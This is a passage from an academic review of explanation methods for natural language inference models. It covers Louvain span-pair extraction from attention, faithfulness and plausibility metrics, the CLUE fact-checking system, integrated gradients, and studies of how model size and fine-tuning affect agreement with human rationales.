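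The method then builds a graph whose nodes are the words of the two texts. Its only links are the attention weights between premise words and hypothesis words. It next finds communities, which are groups of words with strong links to each other and weak links to words outside the group.

For this, Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, which researchers developed for large networks. It looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. In an undirected graph, modularity is

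$$Q = \sum_g \left[\frac{w_g}{m} - \left(\frac{k_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $m$ is the total weight of all links, $w_g$ is the weight of the links inside group $g$, and $k_g$ adds up the link weights of every word in the group. The first term is the share of the total weight that falls inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if the words kept their total weights but formed links at random.

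Among just the four contrasting words in the example pair, the links might have weights of 0.4 for women–men, 0.4 for running–walking, 0.1 for women–walking and 0.1 for running–men. The total weight is then 1, and each word's links add up to 0.5. The group of "women" and "men" contains a link of weight 0.4, compared with $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$ expected by chance, so it contributes 0.15. The group of "running" and "walking" also contributes 0.15.

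| Grouping | Modularity |
|---|---|
| women + men, running + walking | 0.30 |
| all four words together | 0 |
| each word alone | −0.25 |
| women + walking, running + men | −0.30 |

Louvain starts with each word in its own group and moves one word at a time to a neighbouring group if that raises modularity, so it doesn't have to compare every possible grouping. Moving "women" in with "men" gains 0.275, while moving it in with "walking" would lose 0.025. Moving "running" in with "walking" gains another 0.275, bringing modularity to 0.30. No further move raises modularity, so the algorithm stops.

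The real graph is directed, because "men" can attend to "women" more than "women" attends to "men". The gain from moving word $i$ into a group therefore uses incoming and outgoing weights separately:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,\text{in}}}{m} - \frac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,\Sigma^{\text{in}} + k_i^{\text{in}}\,\Sigma^{\text{out}}}{m^2}$$

Here $k_{i,\text{in}}$ is the weight of the links between the word and the group, $k_i^{\text{out}}$ and $k_i^{\text{in}}$ are the word's total outgoing and incoming weights, and $\Sigma^{\text{out}}$ and $\Sigma^{\text{in}}$ are the same totals for the group. When the weights are equal in both directions, the gains are the same as before.

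Within each community, the method joins neighbouring words from the same text into spans and pairs every premise span with every hypothesis span. Each pair's score is the sum of the weights between its words. In the small example, the pairs are women–men and running–walking, each with a score of 0.4. If both instances of "Two" were in the first community, the method would pair "Two women" with "Two men" instead.

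Summing link weights favours long spans, because adding a word can only raise the total. Sun and colleagues divide the sum by the number of words in the two spans, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If every link has a weight of 0.1, a pair of single words has one link and scores 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, while a pair of two-word spans has four links and scores 0.4 / 4 = 0.10.

Finding communities also does not prove that a connection is strong. If the four weights were 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, Louvain would return the same two groups, with a modularity of only 0.02.

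### How the extracted spans perform

Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the three highest-ranked span pairs for each input with the Random Phrase and Part Phrase baselines. Post-hoc accuracy was much higher for the extracted spans, so models that saw only these spans often still gave the right label. The extracted spans also did slightly better on sufficiency, but the baselines did much better on comprehensiveness. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call the method's success modest.

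The comprehensiveness result is worrying because removing random spans affects the model's prediction more than removing the extracted ones. Some texts contain several reasons for their label, which could explain a low score but not why random spans have a larger effect.

Span length might explain this result. If the researchers reused the baselines they had matched to the human annotations, the extracted spans could have been longer or shorter than the random ones. Sun and colleagues later compared explanations that changed the same number of words, using BERT and BART (a model with both an encoder and a decoder) on SNLI and FEVER. They applied Louvain to attention weights, bivariate Shapley values and layer-wise attention attribution. Span pairs always beat the random baseline on comprehensiveness but never came first. Lists of single words did best in seven of the twelve cases, and word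 pairs did best in the other five.

Span pairs ranked first for sufficiency in seven of the twelve cases, but on FEVER they did little or no better than the random baseline. Sun and colleagues attribute the good sufficiency to the coherence of the spans, and the weaker comprehensiveness to words that add context without affecting the prediction. Both studies suggest that extracted spans are better at preserving a prediction than at including everything the prediction depends on. These results don't measure how well the spans overlap with human annotations.

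Ray Choudhury and colleagues also print seven top-ranked pairs from SNLI and judge four of them correct:

| Label | Extracted pair | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One tan girl – a boy | correct |
| Contradiction | feeling – is | incorrect |
| Entailment | ocean waves – beach | correct |
| Entailment | hand – together | incorrect |
| Neutral | A couple – married | correct |
| Neutral | girl – daughter | correct |
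| Neutral | while – watches | incorrect |

These are illustrations, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. The pair "hand" and "together" may be partly right, because the premise says that a couple walk "hand in hand", which is good reason to conclude that they are walking together. The method seems to have found part of the right link but cut the phrase short. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that span boundaries may not match those of real phrases. A community that included "are" would likewise produce "women are".

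The method also doesn't name relations. It can link "women" to "men", but its output doesn't distinguish antonyms from synonyms, as SpanEx's annotators had to. It produces one set of spans, while the annotators marked two levels. Because it uses only one head, it misses any contrast that the model handles in another. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that future work use a graph with a separate layer for each head.

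### Links that cannot affect the prediction

The choice of layer causes a more basic problem. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the last layer because it produces the vector at the classification marker, the only vector the classifier reads. But the only attention weights in that layer that affect this vector are the marker's own. The weight from "men" to "women" changes only the output at "men", so it has no effect on the classification.

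Replacing every weight between the two texts in the last layer with a random number would therefore leave the model's prediction unchanged. A gradient-based score for these weights would be zero. In earlier layers, weights between the two texts can matter, because later layers can carry information from "men" to the marker.

The last-layer attention weights may still be informative. The layer computes them from the vectors below it, which do feed into the prediction, and words that were important there may receive high weights again. This would explain why Sun and colleagues found attention and Shapley values to be the best starting points for comprehensive span pairs. But a span pair can score well because it contains important words, even if the model never used the link between them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that their graph can be built from any method that scores word pairs,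 so replacing the last-layer weights would be fairly easy.

### Word groups and visible decisions

In the 2021 paper whose removal protocol SpanEx follows, Chen and colleagues use word-group masks to avoid scoring every pair. Their method sorts words from both texts into groups and estimates how much each group as a whole contributes to the prediction. Ideally, it would put "women" and "men" in one group and "running" and "walking" in another. Because it learns the groups by masking words and observing the model's output, they are more directly connected to the prediction than last-layer attention is. However, Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that the grouped words can come from anywhere in the texts and may not form meaningful phrases. A group also has no internal structure, so it doesn't show which of its words the model compared.

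Another approach is to build a model whose reasons are visible from the start. The span-level NLI system from 2022, trained partly on e-SNLI's highlights, uses fixed rules to derive the overall label from its span labels. If any span is contradictory, the pair is labeled a contradiction. If no span is contradictory but at least one is neutral, the pair is labeled neutral. Otherwise, it is labeled entailment. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) applies a similar idea to short facts extracted from the text.

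In the running example, the span-level system might label both "Two men" and "are walking" as contradictions. The answer follows from these labels by rule, so nobody has to estimate whether they influenced it. But a neural network still produces each label. It could label "are walking" a contradiction because it compared the phrase with "are running", or because "walking" often appears in contradictions. The rules reveal how the labels determine the answer, but not how the system connected each span to the premise.

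### Explaining uncertainty in fact-checking

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, apply span extraction to models that write text. Their system, CLUE, takes a claim and two pieces of evidence and explains in words why the model is unsure of its verdict. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the three label probabilities:

$$u = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

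Probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 give an uncertainty of about 0.33, while an even split gives the maximum, about 1.10.

CLUE uses the Louvain method to extract pairs of spans that link the claim to each of the two pieces of evidence, and the two pieces of evidence to each other. A second model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three highest-ranked pairs into the prompt, and the first model generates a verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty. A variant also steers the model's attention towards the selected spans during generation by multiplying the attention to all other words by 0.01 in 100 heads before rescaling.

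Extracting and labelling the links adds about two seconds to the 15 seconds that a plain prompt takes. The labels provide the relation names that SpanEx's method lacks, but they come from GPT-4o, and the model whose uncertainty CLUE explains may relate the two spans differently. CLUE also takes its links from the last layer, which causes the same problem as in BERT. A generative model predicts its next word from the vector at the final position, so last-layer attention between the claim and the evidence cannot change the verdict.

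To test whether the explanations were faithful, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into 600 inputs from each of two fact-checking datasets, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (claims closer to those that fact-checkers handle). They recorded how much each insertion changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two, so a positive value means explanations tend to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty more.

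| | HealthVer: plain prompt | HealthVer: spans | HealthVer: spans and steering | DRUID: plain prompt | DRUID: spans | DRUID: spans and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improves the score in every case, and four of the six results with steering are significant at the 1% level. But even the highest correlation, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The significance test also treats 12 insertions into the same input as independent observations, which probably overstates the certainty.

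It isn't clear how much the extracted links contributed. The plain prompt contained no spans, and the main comparison didn't test randomly chosen ones, so supplying any spans might have helped. The explanations mentioned only 8% to 44% of the span pairs that CLUE supplied. The choice of model seems to matter more. On HealthVer, a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.12 with the plain prompt, well above the scores of the three models in the table with CLUE. Adding spans and steering raised its score to 0.18.

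Twelve people ranked the three kinds of explanation for 40 claims. Sun, Warren and colleagues report that a CLUE explanation came first 67% to 78% of the time, which is at least about twice as often as the plain one. But two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random rankings would put one of them first 67% of the time. For overall quality, a CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE and 1.97 for the plain prompt. The raters also agreed very little. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was below 0.1 in 16 of 20 comparisons.

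The researchers also checked 150 extracted pairs by hand. In 35 of them, at least one span was incomplete or too vague to interpret, such as "D" in place of "vitamin D", or "is not". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 pairs correctly. In 12 of its 21 errors, it labelled an agreeing pair as unrelated, typically because a span was incomplete. Thirteen of the mislabelled pairs later appeared in the written explanations.

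## How the overlap between model and human explanations is scored

Researchers can compare the links a method extracts from a model with the links people marked between the same two texts. In the example pair, people link "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". An extraction method returns a longer list of links, ranked by importance, and these two may appear anywhere in it or not at all. A good overlap score should be higher when they appear near the top.

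### Average precision

The usual score comes from research on search engines. It treats the links people marked as the relevant documents and the model's list as the search results. At each rank $i$, precision $P_i$ is the share of the links so far that people marked, and recall $R_i$ is the share of the human links that the list has found so far. Average precision combines them:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

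Suppose a model's list for the running pair begins like this:

| Rank | Link | Marked by people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | women–men | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | women–walking | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | running–walking | yes | 2/3 | 1 |

Recall rises only at ranks 1 and 3, so the score is the average of the precision at those two ranks, (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The score would be 1 if the human links were at ranks 1 and 2, and 0.58 if they were at ranks 2 and 3. A human link missing from the list contributes zero, so a list containing only women–men would score 0.5.

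Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for many pairs of texts. According to the information retrieval textbook that Stanford NLP hosts online, it has especially good discrimination and stability among measures of search quality. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. A method that ranked the 16 possible links between the running sentences at random would score 0.26 on average.

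### Words and links

Sun and colleagues use average precision to score agreement at two levels. Interaction-level agreement measures whether the model's list contains the links people marked. For word-level agreement, they split the links into words and check only whether people marked those words.

A model can score well on word-level agreement but poorly on interaction-level agreement if it picks the words people cite but links them differently. Suppose its two strongest links are women–walking and running–men, followed by the two human links. The top two links contain exactly the four words people cite, so word-level agreement is perfect. The human links rank third and fourth, so interaction-level agreement is (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.42.

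Word-level agreement is also easier to reach by chance. The running pair has eight words and people cite four of them, so randomly ranking the words scores 0.62 on average, while randomly ranking the links scores 0.26. A score of 0.62 is therefore only chance level for words but well above chance for links.

The length of an explanation also affects its score. The top item is one word in a list of words, two words in a list of word pairs, and perhaps four in a list of span pairs, as with "Two women" and "Two men". If researchers cut every list after the same number of items, the span list would contain the most words and have the most chances to include the ones people marked. Extra items at the end of a list never lower average precision, so the longest explanation would have an unfair advantage.

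Sun and colleagues therefore give every explanation the same number of words, as in their removal tests. They also compare each type of explanation with randomly chosen words, word pairs or span pairs, matched to the average length of the extracted spans.

### How well BERT and BART agree with annotators

Sun and colleagues scored explanations for BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER. These were the three kinds they had compared in removal tests: single words, word pairs and Louvain span pairs. They produced each kind in three ways, using Shapley values, attention weights or a gradient-based technique, which was integrated gradients for single words and layer-wise attention attribution for pairs. The human annotations came from SpanEx and, for words in SNLI, from e-SNLI. FEVER has no word highlights, so the researchers used the words in SpanEx's low-level links.

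These are the interaction-level scores, in percent:

| | Shapley | Attention | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI: span pairs | 30.18 | 57.40 | 39.40 | 33.82 |
| BERT, SNLI: word pairs | 29.02 | 37.02 | 35.06 | 23.42 |
| BERT, FEVER: span pairs | 19.92 | 28.12 | 27.45 | 19.33 |
| BERT, FEVER: word pairs | 3.96 | 10.27 | 21.30 | 10.23 |
| BART, SNLI: span pairs | 37.36 | 47.33 | 34.18 | 28.25 |
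| BART, SNLI: word pairs | 32.36 | 35.17 | 33.06 | 13.80 |
| BART, FEVER: span pairs | 22.86 | 20.66 | 18.72 | 16.76 |
| BART, FEVER: word pairs | 4.71 | 2.64 | 10.54 | 8.64 |

Span pairs agreed with annotators better than word pairs in all 12 comparisons, and Sun and colleagues conclude that spans are more plausible to people because they are more coherent. But random span pairs also scored 8 to 14 points higher than random word pairs, so part of the advantage comes from the format. Span pairs improved on their random baseline by more than word pairs did on theirs in only six of the 12 comparisons. For BART on SNLI, word pairs showed the larger improvement with all three techniques.

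The best score in the table, 57.40% for BERT on SNLI, is about what a list would score if it ranked two human links second and third. That is well above chance but far from a perfect match. It would be easier to judge beside the score one annotator's links would get against another's. That score would also fall short of 100%, because under exact matching about half of the span pairs in SpanEx were marked by only one of the three annotators.

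Another problem is that this best score comes from last-layer attention weights between the two texts, which cannot affect BERT's classification. The explanation most similar to people's reasons therefore consists of links the model could not have used in that layer to choose its label.

The word-level scores are higher but say less:

| | Shapley | Attention | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
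| BERT, SNLI: span pairs | 75.63 | 78.26 | 76.52 | 76.96 |
| BERT, SNLI: word pairs | 74.89 | 79.60 | 73.19 | 74.96 |
| BERT, SNLI: single words | 75.54 | 77.62 | 70.74 | 76.33 |
| BERT, FEVER: span pairs | 66.95 | 68.71 | 72.24 | 67.50 |
| BERT, FEVER: word pairs | 66.90 | 67.29 | 70.50 | 65.86 |
| BERT, FEVER: single words | 58.07 | 56.88 | 61.07 | 63.10 |
| BART, SNLI: span pairs | 80.16 | 76.28 | 82.76 | 70.04 |
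| BART, SNLI: word pairs | 84.90 | 75.92 | 86.06 | 75.32 |
| BART, SNLI: single words | 65.74 | 73.71 | 70.44 | 73.34 |
| BART, FEVER: span pairs | 68.77 | 65.33 | 70.22 | 69.51 |
| BART, FEVER: word pairs | 67.01 | 63.40 | 70.98 | 68.11 |
| BART, FEVER: single words | 59.43 | 52.15 | 57.56 | 60.93 |

Random explanations score between 61% and 77%, which suggests that the human annotations cover most of the words in these texts. That leaves little room for a good explanation to score higher. Even so, single words scored below their random baseline in 10 of the 12 cases. The other two, both based on attention, scored above it by about a point or less. Sun and colleagues note that explanations sometimes emphasise words with little meaning, such as prepositions, and that this could come from the model or from the technique.

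Another measure, simulatability, is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. A second network stood in for the person in these tests. Span pairs helped most in the majority of cases, improving F1 by up to 7.9 points, although single words improved it by 8.3 points in one test of BART.

### The trade-off with comprehensiveness

Span pairs agreed best with annotators at the interaction level, but they never scored highest on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and suggest that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to people. In a 2026 thesis, Sun cites the trade-off as a reason to evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately.

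At least part of the trade-off arises because people mark whole phrases. Suppose each explanation of the example pair may contain four words. If the explanation lists the single words "women", "men", "running" and "walking", deleting them removes both contrasts between the texts. If it uses the spans "Two women" and "Two men", deleting them removes only one contrast. Annotators asked for high-level spans would have marked exactly those two spans, so including "Two" brings the explanation closer to theirs but weakens its effect on the prediction.

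Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often score poorly on comprehensiveness, so an extraction method that reproduced the human marks perfectly would often score poorly too.

The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is also mostly limited to one half of the usual test of faithfulness, since span pairs did best on the other half, sufficiency, in most cases. The conflict is not inevitable. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), training on human rationales made explanations more plausible while their faithfulness stayed the same or improved.

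As further evidence for the trade-off, Sun and colleagues report that Shapley values, which did well on comprehensiveness, gave the worst interaction-level agreement. With BERT, Shapley values did rank last for both types of pair on both datasets. With BART, they ranked last only for word pairs on SNLI, and they ranked first for span pairs on FEVER. The pattern may therefore have more to do with BERT than with Shapley values.

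### Why a low score has two readings

When the links extracted from a model don't match people's, the model may be deciding differently from people, or it may be using the same links while the extraction method reports others. The overlap score doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

For BERT on SNLI, the measured agreement with annotators depended heavily on the method used to extract span pairs. Span pairs extracted with Shapley values had 30.18% agreement, which is below chance, while those extracted with attention had 57.40%. The fine-tuned model and the annotators were the same both times, so the 27-point difference must come from the extraction method.

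Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, faced the same difficulty. None of the empirical tests they considered could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and the effects of damaged inputs. Comparing attributions with human marks didn't solve the problem. One image-recognition test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. But a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it is sitting on, and an accurate method would then put some of the attribution outside the box.

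"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" states axioms that any good method for scoring input features should meet, and derives a method from them. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if an input differs from a neutral baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Another, implementation invariance, requires the same scores for two networks that always give the same outputs, even if they compute them differently.

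The gradient at the input fails the test of sensitivity. Take a function that rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so $x$ would get no credit. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along the whole straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

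$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

The scores of all features add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. For text, the baseline can be all-zero word vectors. If a model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.33 for that baseline and 0.92 for the running pair, the scores of all the words would sum to 0.59. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than computing Shapley values requires for a long text.

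Attribution methods can satisfy good axioms and still assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it alone determines the output along the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

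A contrast between two texts, such as "women" in one and "men" in the other, depends on both words, much as the smaller of two inputs is high only when both are high. Two reputable explanation methods could therefore divide the credit for the same contrast differently between the two words, and their overlap with human marks would differ too.

### What people expect a model to use

Annotators for SpanEx and e-SNLI explained why a label is right. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) instead examines whether models use the words people expect them to, which it calls "importance alignment".

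The human explanations come from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built by having people try to fool a model. Each writer saw a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label, and then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why. Two other people then checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

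The dataset has three rounds. In the first, writers tried to make BERT-large err. The later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models that had also been trained on data from the earlier rounds. The writers' attempts produced a confirmed error 18.33% of the time in the first round and between 8% and 9% of the time in the later ones.

In one example, the passage describes a Mexican journalist and mentions "his assassination". The hypothesis is that another person "laid waste to" him. The passage entails this, but the model predicted neutral. The writer explained that another person must have killed the journalist, since he was assassinated, and guessed that the model had not recognised the phrase "laid waste".

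That explanation combines a reason for the correct label with a theory about why the model got it wrong. A model could therefore align well with such explanations because it is misled by the words people expect to mislead it. Its mistakes would then be predictable, which is useful, but it wouldn't necessarily be reasoning like a person.

Prasad and colleagues used three procedures, which they call oracles, to turn each explanation into a score for every word of the input. The hard oracle gives a word 1 if it also appears in the explanation and 0 otherwise, ignoring very common words. It is simple, but it only counts exact matches. In the example, it would mark "laid" and "waste" but miss "assassination" because the writer used "assassinated".

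The soft oracle is meant to capture such paraphrases. It uses a second network that reads the two texts together with an explanation, which half the time belongs to them and otherwise comes from another example. The network predicts both the NLI label and whether the explanation belongs to the texts, which makes six possible answers. Integrated gradients then shows which input words influenced the network's predictions.

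For the expert oracle, three of the researchers read each explanation and marked the words they thought its writer considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it. The marking took a long time, so they did it for only 60 examples, 20 from each round.

Prasad and colleagues took the absolute value of the model's integrated gradients score for each word, because the explanations covered both what should push a model towards the right label and what might push it away. They then calculated the correlation $r$ between these scores and the oracle's for each example.

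A correlation can arise for uninteresting reasons. A model might always give high scores to words in certain positions, or to a common word that happens to turn up in many explanations. As a control, Prasad and colleagues calculated a second correlation, $r'$, using an explanation written for a different example. Importance alignment is the average difference between the two over a dataset $D$, after a transformation that makes correlations easier to average:

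$$\Delta A = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\bigl[\operatorname{arctanh}(r) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r')\bigr]\right)$$

If the correlation were 0.5 with the right explanation and 0.2 with the wrong one, the alignment would be 0.33.

The control is useful but doesn't rule out every trivial cause of overlap. An explanation of the journalist example will repeat nouns and verbs from the passage, while an explanation about a rugby match will repeat hardly any of them. So a model that scored all nouns and verbs highly, whatever the label, would probably beat the control with the hard oracle.

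### Eight models from 2020

Prasad and colleagues tested base and large versions of three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), along with a recurrent network and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. They trained all eight models on SNLI, FEVER, ANLI and another NLI dataset, MultiNLI. The table gives each model's alignment on the 60 examples that the experts marked and its accuracy on ANLI's development set, where guessing would score about 33%.

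| | Hard oracle | Soft oracle | Expert oracle | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 48.02% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 50.47% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 52.33% |
| BERT-large | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 49.24% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 55.37% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 58.06% |
| Recurrent network | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0.29 | 40.00% |
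| Bag of words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 35.82% |

BERT-base scored highest on all three measures, and every base model scored higher than its large version. On the expert measure, the base models averaged 0.34 and the large ones 0.23. The bag-of-words model scored close to zero, so small size alone wasn't enough for a high score. But the recurrent network, which was right only 40% of the time, scored higher on the expert measure than all three large models.

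Alignment did not reliably correlate with accuracy. The expert measure correlated with accuracy on ANLI ($r = 0.42$), but only because the bag-of-words model scored poorly on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04. None of the three measures correlated significantly with overall accuracy on HANS, which tests whether NLI models rely on word overlap. Prasad and colleagues conclude that accuracy and alignment are complementary ways to evaluate a model.

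The three oracles are not interchangeable, since the hard oracle's word scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.24 and the soft oracle's at only 0.14. The soft oracle is especially doubtful for the two simplest models. It uses a second network of the same design as the model under test, and for these designs that network was right only about 20% of the time, barely better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six answers. Scores from a network that has hardly learned the task can't represent what people expect. The expert measure is more convincing, but it depends on 60 examples and the judgement of three people who ran the study.

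Prasad and colleagues also scored only examples that models got wrong, because ANLI has explanations only for cases where a writer fooled the original model. All the models failed the 60 expert examples. A model might use the expected words when it is right and different ones when it is wrong, and these scores would show only the words it uses when it is wrong. The errors aren't a typical sample either. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes how writers converge on whatever is hard for the model they are trying to fool, such as numbers in the first round.

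The difference between base and large models also has two possible explanations. Large models may really depend on words that people don't expect, or integrated gradients may describe large models less accurately because they have twice as many layers as the base models. The study used only one attribution method, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

### Later evidence on model size

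Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, repeated the comparison with a different method, LIME, on a later family of encoders, DeBERTaV3. They used four model sizes, from 22 to 304 million parameters, all already fine-tuned for NLI. To explain a prediction, LIME removes many different combinations of words from the text, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights are used as the word scores.

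Heyen and colleagues measured overlap with e-SNLI's highlights by intersection over union. If $H$ is the set of words people highlighted and $M$ the set of top-ranked words from the model, then

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

If people highlight "women", "men", "running" and "walking", and the model's top four words are "women", "men", "walking" and the first "Two", the sets share three of five distinct words, so the score is 0.6. Unlike average precision, this score ignores the order of the model's top words and depends on where the researchers cut off the list. Heyen and colleagues kept as many words as people highlighted on average, about 19% of the input.

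| DeBERTaV3 | Parameters | Overlap (IOU) | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 22 million | 0.282 | 0.726 | 92.0% |
| Small | 44 million | 0.259 | 0.724 | 92.2% |
| Base | 86 million | 0.254 | 0.764 | 93.1% |
| Large | 304 million | 0.256 | 0.778 | 93.2% |

Overlap stayed roughly flat as accuracy and comprehensiveness rose, but with only 100 examples and standard errors of about 0.017, the results would also fit a small decline. Heyen and colleagues take the flat overlap as a sign that LIME's explanations of the models are inaccurate, because they assume that a more accurate model should agree more with people. That assumption is weak because the largest model was only 1.2 points more accurate than the smallest, and it may have gained those points without becoming more like people.

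The highlighting rules probably lower the scores as well. For all four models, overlap was lowest on neutral pairs. In these pairs, e-SNLI's workers could not highlight any words in the premise, so any premise word that LIME ranked highly counted as a mismatch.

Results differ for much larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all larger than the encoders Prasad and colleagues used. These models generate text and follow instructions, and were not fine-tuned for this test. Each model first classified whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, then made a minimal edit to the premise meant to reverse its answer, and finally classified the edited version.

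Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of edits that fell on words people had highlighted in e-SNLI. Averaged over three ways of prompting, this share rose from 0.257 for the smallest Llama model to 0.505 for the largest, and from 0.341 to 0.498 for Qwen. Larger models also reversed their own answers far more often, with the largest Llama model succeeding 88.5% of the time and the smallest 19.8%.

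Most of the gain in overlap, however, came at the small end of the size range. Averaging the reported scores in the same way gives 0.478 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.482 for the Qwen model with 7 billion. Models about ten times larger scored only two or three points higher. The early gain may partly reflect the smallest models' trouble with the task itself, since an edit that fails to change the answer is poor evidence of what the answer depended on.

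*Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021) similarly found that people rated larger models' written explanations as more plausible, except when the explanations were for entailments. Those got much lower ratings than explanations of the other labels, and the ratings did not improve with model size.

These studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Prasad and colleagues compared attributions on errors with people's expectations, Heyen and colleagues compared attributions with highlights, and Kalyvas and colleagues looked at which words a model edited when asked. A larger model might be better at finding the words people consider decisive, even if its own answer depends on those words no more than a smaller model's does.

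Kalyvas and colleagues' comparison of prompts gives some reason to suspect this. One prompt required the model to list the words that caused its answer before editing them. This prompt produced the highest overlap with human highlights in 15 of 20 settings, including those from a second task on film reviews. But the edits reversed the model's answer less reliably than when the model made its prediction and its edit in a single conversation. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching from the plain prompt to the one that listed words first raised the overlap on e-SNLI from 0.460 to 0.507 and lowered the share of reversed answers from 94.7% to 90.3%.

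## How fine-tuning changes the match with human evidence

Showing what fine-tuning changes requires comparing the same model before and after training, whereas Prasad and colleagues compared finished models with one another. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024), using three open models that generate text: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model for ten passes over up to 5,000 examples of a task, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The tasks included e-SNLI and a version of FEVER with two labels, "supports" and "refutes". Both tasks had 300 test examples. The training data contained texts and labels but no human rationales, so any closer match with people had to come from learning the task.

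### Named words and gradient scores

Fayyaz and colleagues obtained each model's reasons in two ways. First, they gave the model both texts and the correct label and asked it for the $k$ most important words, where $k$ was the number of words people had marked. Second, they used attributions. The simplest, saliency, measures how strongly the output for the label responds to a tiny change in each word's vector. Input×Gradient also accounts for the vector's size. Both methods use only the gradient at the input, which Sundararajan and colleagues showed can miss a feature that matters.

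The researchers used F1 to compare the model's top $k$ words with the words people marked. F1 combines the share of the model's words that people marked and the share of people's words that the model picked. When both lists have $k$ words, the two shares are equal, and F1 equals that share. If people mark "women", "men", "running" and "walking" and the model picks "women", "men", "walking" and "Two", three of the four words match, so the score is 75 out of 100. Words picked at random score roughly the share of the text that people marked.

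| | e-SNLI before | e-SNLI after | FEVER before | FEVER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, named words | 40.08 | 35.29 | 26.24 | 26.45 |
| Mistral, saliency | 46.46 | 49.69 | 37.96 | 40.44 |
| Llama-2, named words | 45.65 | 44.33 | 20.89 | 20.43 |
| Llama-2, saliency | 34.92 | 46.56 | 30.52 | 38.52 |
| Llama-3, named words | 43.07 | 30.03 | 28.76 | 32.58 |
| Llama-3, saliency | 41.42 | 44.62 | 34.29 | 35.61 |
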